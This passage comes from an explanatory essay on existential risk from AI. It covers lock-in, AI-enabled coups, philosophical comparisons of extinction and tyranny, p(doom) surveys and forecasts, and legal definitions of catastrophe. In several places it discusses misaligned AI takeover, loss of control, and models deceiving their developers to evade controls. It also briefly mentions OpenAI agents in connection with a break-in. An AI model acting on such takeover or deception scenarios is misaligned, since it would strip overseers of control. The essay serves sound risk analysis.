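Some permanent commitments look attractive. Since 1949 Germany's constitution has forbidden amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its democratic system. MacAskill accepts that society may have to fix some institutions in place to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in, and calls this the "lock-in paradox". In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if some lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". The review criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to individual conscience and to the views of people alive today.

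MacAskill's ideal is a *long reflection*, a safe and stable period, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people work out what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to arrange this, and to limit competition between countries in the meantime, could easily become the permanent ruler that MacAskill fears. This is a problem for MacAskill's remedy, but if anything it supports his concern about permanent rule. Rules enforced by AI could also be harder to escape than rules enforced by people. Human judges uphold the German clause, and a later generation determined to be rid of it could refuse to obey them. If an incorruptible AGI with an army enforced such a clause, there might be nobody able to refuse, which would be reassuring only if the people who wrote it had made no mistakes.

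### What this view would protect first

On this view, the priority is to keep people able to change course. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space, making commitments explicitly temporary and slowing the period of explosive AI progress as ways to keep options open. MacAskill cautions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that his proposals are brief and that nobody has examined them in depth.

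The measures against coups are the most concrete. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, and to let outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties. They also want companies to reveal what their most capable systems can do and share access to them, so that no small group has abilities nobody else can match. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers and divide control of it among many officers. Most of these protections must be in place early, since a leader who already commanded a loyal automated army would have no reason to accept them.

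If the first owners of distant star systems can never be removed, the rules for claiming those systems have to be in place before the first launch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it is much less specific about what companies may take.

Temporary commitments are harder to end than they look. In 2001 the US Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the rest until it let them lapse in 2020. Governments will probably want emergency powers during a period of very fast AI progress, and some of those powers may be justified. An expiry date would protect people better if renewal required a large majority and the officials who used the powers had no say in the vote.

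## Whether the end of the species is worse than the other outcomes

Measures against extinction can conflict with those against permanent tyranny. A world authority could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, but it could also become the permanent ruler that Hanson warned about. Anyone choosing between such risks needs some idea of how much worse extinction would be than the other outcomes.

Philosophers usually start from a comparison that Derek Parfit (1984) made in *Reasons and Persons*. He described three outcomes:

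1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Almost everybody agrees that peace is the best of these and the war that kills everyone is the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He expected most people to say yes, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

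If only deaths count, Parfit is wrong. With today's 8.3 billion people, the 99% war kills about 8.2 billion, and the total war kills only 83 million more. His answer depends on what comes afterwards. It assumes that the surviving 1% eventually rebuild civilisation, as Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains, and that their descendants would have a long future. Parfit pointed out that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. His answer also assumes that this future would be good on the whole, and that it is a loss if the people in it never exist, or if nobody achieves what they would have achieved in science, art and justice.

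Bostrom's estimate of the number of future lives shows how much depends on that last premise. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Let *w* be how much an unlived future life counts compared with the death of someone alive today. The difference between the two wars is then greater if

83 million + *w* × 10¹⁶ > 8.2 billion,

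which is true whenever *w* is more than about one millionth. So with a future that long, nearly any weight above zero supports Parfit.

Parfit's argument is weakest for people who think humanity will soon destroy itself anyway. If other dangers gave humanity a 10% risk of extinction every century, it would last about ten more centuries on average. With Bostrom's population figure, that is only 10 billion lives, so an unlived life would have to count for about 80% as much as a death for the argument to hold.

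### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the smaller catastrophe's death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between nobody and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

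The main samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Each participant saw one version of the question. In one version, the catastrophe struck zebras. In another, it made people sterile without killing them. In a third, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future. In the "utopia" version, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The researchers also questioned 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

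| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order*

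Parfit was right that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think participants concentrated on the immediate victims and neglected the distant future. The zebra and sterility versions support the claim about victims, although the effect of sterility in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. The reminder about long-term consequences supports the claim about the future. But half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still didn't find extinction uniquely bad after the reminder, so neglect can't be the whole explanation. Some people may doubt that the future will be good, or may not think that people who are never born lose anything.

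Participants who got the utopia version read that the future would be wonderful, but also that humanity was certain to recover and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The higher percentages therefore can't show how much the quality of the future matters by itself. The table also leaves out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, including a third of the Oxford students who got the plain question.

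More recent surveys suggest that people care about extinction but do not put it first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. Between 6% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest chose neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

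In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it against seven other issues and on average put it sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Coleman and colleagues also found that people said extinction would deserve top priority at a lower probability if they were first asked about a threat to a single city. Being asked this first didn't change how they wanted to divide resources, which suggests that people don't set their priorities by multiplying probabilities by stakes.

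### Who loses if nobody is left

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between *going extinct*, the process in which people die out, and *being extinct*, the state afterwards. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts the main positions into three groups. *Equivalence views* hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. *Further-loss views* hold that the absence of humans afterwards is an extra loss. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that this absence would be an improvement. People in all three groups can condemn an AI that kills everyone, because they can all object to the killing.

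Bostrom and Ord hold further-loss views, mainly because of the number of good lives that would never be lived. Ord also argues that extinction would end a partnership between generations, in which each inherits knowledge and institutions and can improve them before passing them on. He adds that humans may be the only beings able to understand the universe.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a very different conclusion in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. As a contractualist, she thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and someone who never exists can't reject anything. So on her view, humanity would do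 nothing wrong if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

On this view, extinction seems less exceptional, but permanent tyranny seems just as bad, because every generation born under a tyranny that lasted a million years would have a complaint, while nobody would be alive after an extinction to have one.

Parfit's *non-identity problem* is a difficulty for the principle that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. A worldwide tyranny would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the tyranny hasn't made them worse off. Parfit thought it obvious that lowering the quality of future lives would still be bad, and concluded that the principle must be wrong. A contractualist can avoid the problem, because people can object that others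 have wronged them without claiming that they would otherwise have been better off.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks extinction would harm people alive today even if it didn't shorten their lives. He imagines someone who knows that they will live to a normal age but that Earth will be destroyed 30 days after their death. Scheffler expects such a person would lose interest in much of what they now do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or trying to reform society. He argues in *Death and the Afterlife*, an excerpt from his book published in Boston Review, that in this sense humanity's survival matters more to people than their own survival.

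Nobody has tested Scheffler's prediction, and some people might instead spend more time with their friends. His argument is also a stronger reason to prevent extinction in the near future than in the distant future. A cancer researcher's work depends on there being patients in the next century, but probably not on anyone being alive in a million years. The philosopher Toby Handfield likewise argues that the strongest reasons to delay extinction will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species sooner, which would leave those generations with a painful conflict.

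In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as a great work of art or a natural wonder is. People who value such a thing have a reason to preserve it, but not to make as many copies as possible, so Frick's case against extinction doesn't depend on counting lives. On this view, the difference between Parfit's two wars is large even if humanity would have only a few more centuries, because only the war with 83 million survivors lets humanity continue. But Frick doesn't say how strong this reason is, so it can't settle how much freedom or welfare people should give up to avoid extinction.

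### Comparing tyranny with extinction

Greaves measures other disasters against extinction. She defines the value of humanity's future as whatever would be lost if everyone died immediately and painlessly. Suppose painless extinction scores 0 and the average of all the futures humanity now faces scores 100. The other scores in this table are invented.

| Event | Average score of the remaining futures | Share of the future's value lost |
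|---|---|---|
| 99% die and the survivors rebuild a somewhat poorer world | 80 | 20% |
| AI systems rule for ever and look after people well | 10 to 80, depending on how much self-government matters | 20% to 90% |
| A harsh dictatorship takes over, with a 1% chance of escape | 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 6 | 94% |
| Everyone dies painlessly | 0 | 100% |
| Lasting misery begins, with a 1% chance of escape | 0.99 × (−50) + 0.01 × 100 = −48.5 | 148.5% |

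On this scale, the dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction, even though nobody has died and there is still some hope. Comfortable life under AI rule might be nearly as bad as the dictatorship or no worse than the war, depending on what people value. The scale also gives 8.2 billion deaths very little weight compared with the enormous number of future lives, and many people will think that is a good reason to distrust it.

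A lasting future is worse than extinction if its total value is negative. If happiness and suffering count equally, that means the suffering in all the lives outweighs the happiness. For people who give suffering much more weight, less of it would be enough. Dictatorship alone doesn't guarantee such a future, since people living under today's dictatorships still fall in love, raise children and enjoy meals. The clearest cases are those in which rulers or machines keep huge numbers of people, or conscious computer programs, in misery they can't escape even by dying.

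Such a future wouldn't have to last for ever. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them for their whole lives. By 2200 the sadist and the victims are dead and everything is back to normal. If there were enough victims, this could be as great a loss as extinction. Greaves suggests leaving such cases out of the definition of existential catastrophe because they are unrealistic, though they would be no less bad for that.

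Measuring how bad other outcomes are against extinction works only if extinction is extremely bad, and Greaves acknowledges that people dispute this. Some think suffering matters more than anything else, and others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without them. She expects even these people to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, so more people would agree that permanent tyranny is terrible than that extinction is.

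During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was "better to be red than dead". McMahan (1986) explains that someone who said yes might support a policy on nuclear deterrence that made nuclear war less likely but Soviet domination more likely, as long as the probability of domination didn't rise by much more than the probability of war fell. The same reasoning could justify a powerful world authority to control AI. But the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, whereas a regime with AI police might last far longer, so someone who preferred red to dead in 1986 could consistently reject such an authority today.

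### Whether AI could carry on what matters

Greaves suggests that an intelligent and sentient successor might preserve what made humans matter, and this applies to AI systems too. She even allows for a ruling AI that feels nothing, as long as it creates many other beings with very good lives.

This argument makes the outcome depend on whether AI systems feel anything, and there is no agreed test for that. A language model trained on human writing can describe sadness convincingly whether or not it feels sad. People could therefore mistakenly bring about Ord's dystopia of unfeeling machines, which *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* also lists.

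Other objections would remain even if the successors were conscious and happy. If humanity is valuable in the way Frick describes, a better species could not replace it, just as a better painting could not replace the *Mona Lisa*. On Scheffler's account, whether the successors could take our place depends on the project. A mathematician might be delighted for machines to finish her proof, but saving a minority language for one's grandchildren would become pointless.

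Some of the disagreement is about what "humanity" means. Bostrom and Ord use the word broadly enough to include artificial successors, but Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers do not clearly agree on its meaning.

How the successors take over also matters. People might gradually choose to become something else, and keep the option of stopping. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would have wronged 8.3 billion people, however happy its descendants were. It would also be unlikely to build a good civilisation, because the goals that led it to kill everyone would presumably shape what it built next. The possibility of good successors is therefore a poor reason to accept the risk of an AI takeover, though it is a better reason not to permanently ban every change that would take people beyond *Homo sapiens*.

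### Survival and the quality of what survives

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people who care about the long term may have focused too much on survival. He defines *surviving* as avoiding futures with roughly no value, whether because everyone is dead or because misaligned AI has permanently taken control. He defines *flourishing* as how good the future is if humanity survives, compared with the best one it could realistically achieve. Under these definitions, a human dictatorship or a future full of suffering is a failure of flourishing.

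MacAskill illustrates the comparison with an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future that is 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk to survival would gain

0.20 × 0.10 = 2%

of the value of the best future. Keeping the same risk but making every surviving future as good as possible would gain

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%,

which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the surviving future from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the whole risk to survival. With a 99% chance of surviving and a future only 1% as good as it could be, there would be 9,801 times as much to gain from flourishing.

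In general, if *S* is the chance of surviving and *F* is the quality of the future that follows, there is more to gain from flourishing whenever *S* is greater than *F*. Someone who shares MacAskill's 10% for quality but agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger, and so gives humanity perhaps a 5% chance of surviving, would find about twice as much to gain from survival as from flourishing.

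The 10% is also hard to check. MacAskill thinks the best futures could be so much better than an ordinary idea of utopia that the gap between today's world and that utopia would be tiny by comparison. Someone who thinks a peaceful, free and prosperous world would be most of the way to the best future might put *F* at 70%. With survival still at 80%, improving flourishing could then add less than twice as much value as improving the chance of survival.

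MacAskill's argument also treats an AI takeover as worth roughly nothing. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he describes the fear as permanent disempowerment by "valueless AIs". Such a future could be worth more than nothing if, as Carlsmith allowed, the AIs were conscious and happy, so MacAskill's calculation also depends on what AI successors would be like.

These figures measure only how much there is to gain, not how easily anyone could gain it. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his position, and claims only that flourishing is in the same range of priority as survival. People know at least some ways to make a disaster less likely, but it is much less clear how anyone could make the distant future 2.5 percentage points better. Besides preventing autocracy and governing space, he suggests giving AI good values as well as making it accept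 correction, and deciding carefully about the rights of digital beings. His aim is *viatopia*, his term for a society with very little existential risk, in which many moral views can thrive and people make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures remain open. He doesn't want to commit humanity to any particular utopia.

MacAskill also accepts that morality includes more than producing the best long-term outcome. People have special obligations to those alive now, and he says these generally favour work on survival. A parent could understand his calculation and still prefer preventing a 20% risk of their children's deaths to making the distant future slightly better.

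## What probability estimates and laws count as catastrophe

MacAskill's estimate of a 20% risk to survival includes both extinction and permanent rule by misaligned AI. Other published estimates group outcomes differently, but news reports often list the estimates side by side as though they measured the same risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the probability of catastrophe depends on the definition. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of a permanent AI takeover, and that a takeover would have a 25% chance of killing everyone, which is roughly Greenblatt's estimate. She expects another quarter of takeovers to kill more than a tenth of humanity but leave survivors. She also thinks there is a separate 5% chance that a few people use obedient AI to make their own rule permanent.

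| What "doom" means | Calculation | Her p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.20 × 0.25 | 5% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.25) | 10% |
| AI takeover | 0.20 | 20% |
| Most people permanently lose power, to AI or to a few rulers | 0.20 + 0.05 | 25% |

She could truthfully give a reporter any of these four numbers. If she said 25% and the headline presented it as the chance that everyone dies, the reported figure would be five times her estimate of extinction.

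### What the surveys asked

The most quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. Its general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The researcher in the example would answer 20% or 25%, depending on whether she counts a human dictatorship as disempowerment of the species.

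AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023 and that 1,321 of them answered the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

AI Impacts asked different groups of respondents two other versions of the question. One asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so an outcome caused that way can't be more likely than the same outcome from any AI cause. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues, who published the survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes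 as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes them. The researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the researchers analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

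The median doubled in a year, but changing the question's wording made just as large a difference in 2023. The sample also probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, though the 10% response rate doesn't show whether the people who didn't respond would have given higher or lower estimates.

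Wording had an even larger effect on other answers in the same survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, although that sounds like much the same outcome. Portfolio says the researchers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Experts' answers about human extinction deserve at least as much caution, since their answers vary this much even within their own field.

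Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons for this result, including that people chose to attend and that the organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development to the question.

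### Forecasts that separate deaths from extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on various threats, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed the risks in teams, and FRI paid them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

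The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about catastrophe and extinction in its forecasting tournament. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of all people died within five years. Extinction meant that the world's population fell below 5,000, so it did not require everyone to die. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the medians for all causes combined, and the table adds the tournament's medians for AI alone.

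| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts thought an AI catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction from AI, and superforecasters thought it was more than five times as likely. Neither question covers an AI takeover that kills few people, or a future in which people live comfortably but have no say in what happens.

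These figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The expert sample was also unusual, because many of its members had ties to the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common. A commenter on FRI's announcement quotes a passage from the full report which states that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

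FRI asked about the same scale of catastrophe again between 19 May and 10 June 2026, this time of a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people:

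| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Participants thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Some who considered such an event likely thought larger disasters were unlikely, because they expected an early disaster to frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

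*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold between these two. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, and saw one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

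That is very different from FRI's 1% for the same year, but the two panels were assessing different events. FRI's threshold is the death of more than 10% of humanity, or over 830 million people, which is at least 830 times the other panel's death threshold. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so it would have met the other panel's financial threshold. That panel could have been right about all 18 risks even if none came close to causing human extinction.

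### What individual researchers predicted in autumn 2026

Several researchers have estimated the chance specifically that everyone dies. In a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, Irving gave roughly even odds that "we all die". He gave no time horizon, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

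Palisade doesn't claim that its interviewees are typical. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and safety researchers are over-represented.

Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, told a conference in October that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years. RadarOnline's tabloid report *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) paraphrases the figure, so his exact wording may have differed.

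Hinton has given more than one estimate. He told the BBC in September that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Axios reports his p(doom) as 10% to 20%, but doesn't define the outcome or give a timeframe. It also lists 20% for Elon Musk and 99.99% for AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

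The same list puts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his 2023 remark that something might go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could mean collapse, global tyranny or extinction, and readers can't tell from the remark how likely he thinks each one is. Yoshua Bengio's 20%, from the same year, was for AI turning out "catastrophic", which is just as broad.

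Christiano gave no probability in September but warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano had earlier estimated that about half of takeovers would kill billions of people, so he distinguishes loss of control from extinction.

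### Six versions of 10%

The figure of 10% turns up again and again in this debate, and it is easy to take the repetition for agreement.

| Whose figure | What would happen | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | None |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
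| Panel of Saeri and colleagues, for each of 18 risks (more than 10%) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | None stated |
| Hinton, to the BBC | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None |
| Nanda (at least 10%) | Human extinction | Not reported | None |
| Amodei (lower end) | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | No date | None |

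The dates matter as much as the outcomes. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade until 2100, the total would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%.

A 10% risk spread evenly over the rest of the century is about 1.4% per decade. The risk may not be constant, but Hinton's 10% still describes a very different level of danger from a 10% risk for the whole century. Sienicki and Sienicki write that no probability of this kind is informative without its time span and assumptions. Even careful readers can lose track of the time span. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as covering the next decade, but its summary at the top says "this decade".

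Conditions go missing too. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepted that figure, but thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown and that either would cut the risk to 10%, would arrive at

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

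### Whether anyone knows enough to give a number

*Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, reported on Narayanan and Kapoor's response to the September warnings. They published an essay arguing that AI safety can't depend on alignment alone. It recommended limiting what AI systems can do, using AI in defence, and planning how to recover from attacks. They didn't address Hubinger's figure directly, perhaps because these measures make sense whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 30%.

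In a July 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on probability estimates of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a tested theory of how the event comes about, or on personal judgement. Human extinction has never happened and nobody has a tested theory of how AI would cause it, so these estimates rest on judgement alone. Building AI systems doesn't give anyone special knowledge of the question. A good record on ordinary questions can't show who is right about very rare events either, because a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 0.01% will both look correct as long as nothing happens.

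One reply is that similar events exist if one looks broadly enough. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several *reference classes*, or groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to. They include the effect of humans on other species, the power of governments and companies, and earlier inventions that seemed threatening.

The inventions show how the method works. None has caused human extinction, but concluding that the next one has no chance of doing so would be absurd. A standard statistical correction starts with half an imaginary extinction in one imaginary trial. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next is

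0.5 / (*n* + 1).

This gives about 6% with 7 inventions and about 0.6% with 81, close to the highest and lowest estimates in this class. The result therefore depends largely on how many past inventions one considers threatening. Freitas-Groff admits that this judgement is subjective, and that the correction also strongly affects the result because nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

Across all the classes, estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Average estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control range from about 16% to 26%. Such a wide range supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about any precise percentage. But the estimates give some support to a more modest conclusion, that AI is considerably more likely to gain a great deal of power than to kill everyone.

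The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer the experts' 6% chance of extinction to the superforecasters' 1%. Both groups also underestimated some AI progress. They gave less than a 10% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

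The format of a question can greatly change the probability people give. In a survey of the public, FRI found that estimates were around a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10 million", than when they gave a percentage. A commenter on FRI's announcement asked whether the format also explained the experts' high figures. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but neither the commenter nor the employee could point to a test. Even a hundredfold effect, far smaller than the one in the public survey, could turn 3% into 0.03%.

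People can agree on a probability without having independent knowledge of the risk. When researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the answers converged on 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) suggests that the models were probably repeating published polls. People who have read the same polls may do the same.

None of this justifies treating the risk as zero. A government that does nothing has still judged the danger, even if it never writes down a percentage. The estimates are more useful for showing what a forecaster's view depends on, such as the difference between FRI's slow and rapid scenarios, than for ranking forecasters by how worried they are.

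### What the law counts

Laws avoid the dispute over probabilities by setting a threshold of harm. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

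New York's legislature first set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. After amendments in 2026, the act closely follows California's definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These thresholds are sensibly low, because a law should make companies act long before a disaster threatens the species. But "catastrophic" can mean 51 deaths in California, while for FRI it means more than 830 million. A company could therefore truthfully report a serious catastrophic risk under the law and still consider extinction practically impossible. The laws also have no higher category for extinction, so they put it in the same category as an accident that kills 51 people.

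The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the federal government to assess and plan for the gravest dangers, including those from emerging technologies. It does not regulate AI companies. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

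The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, serves governments as a common scientific reference, though it isn't a law. It treats loss of control as a danger in its own right, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its definition doesn't require any deaths, but the severity can vary, and some experts think loss of control could result in human extinction.

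| Definition | What is enough to meet it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California, and closely similar in New York | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Harm that builds up gradually; a bloodless seizure of power by people with obedient AI; lock-in |
| "Existential risk" in the US act of 2022 | Potential for human extinction | Unrecoverable collapse; permanent disempowerment; lock-in |
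| "Global catastrophic risk" in the same act | Possible major harm or setback to civilisation worldwide | Perhaps a prosperous world in which people have no say |
| "Loss of control" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI beyond anyone's control, with control very hard or impossible to regain | Dictatorship by people whose AI obeys them; attacks by people using AI |

The federal act defines existential risk much more narrowly than Bostrom, Ord and most other researchers do. A permanent tyranny might still count as a setback to civilisation under the act's broader term, but only if officials interpreted the term that way.

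California's law mentions loss of control, though mostly as a route to physical harm. An AI takeover would very probably exceed the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage. Gradual disempowerment would not meet the threshold, because it involves no single incident. A company could hand one decision after another to its AI systems, with every decision lawful and profitable, without ever having a catastrophic risk to report.

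A separate part of SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control that causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception. The OpenAI agents were being tested on hacking skills, not deception, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. It is unclear whether they deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires.
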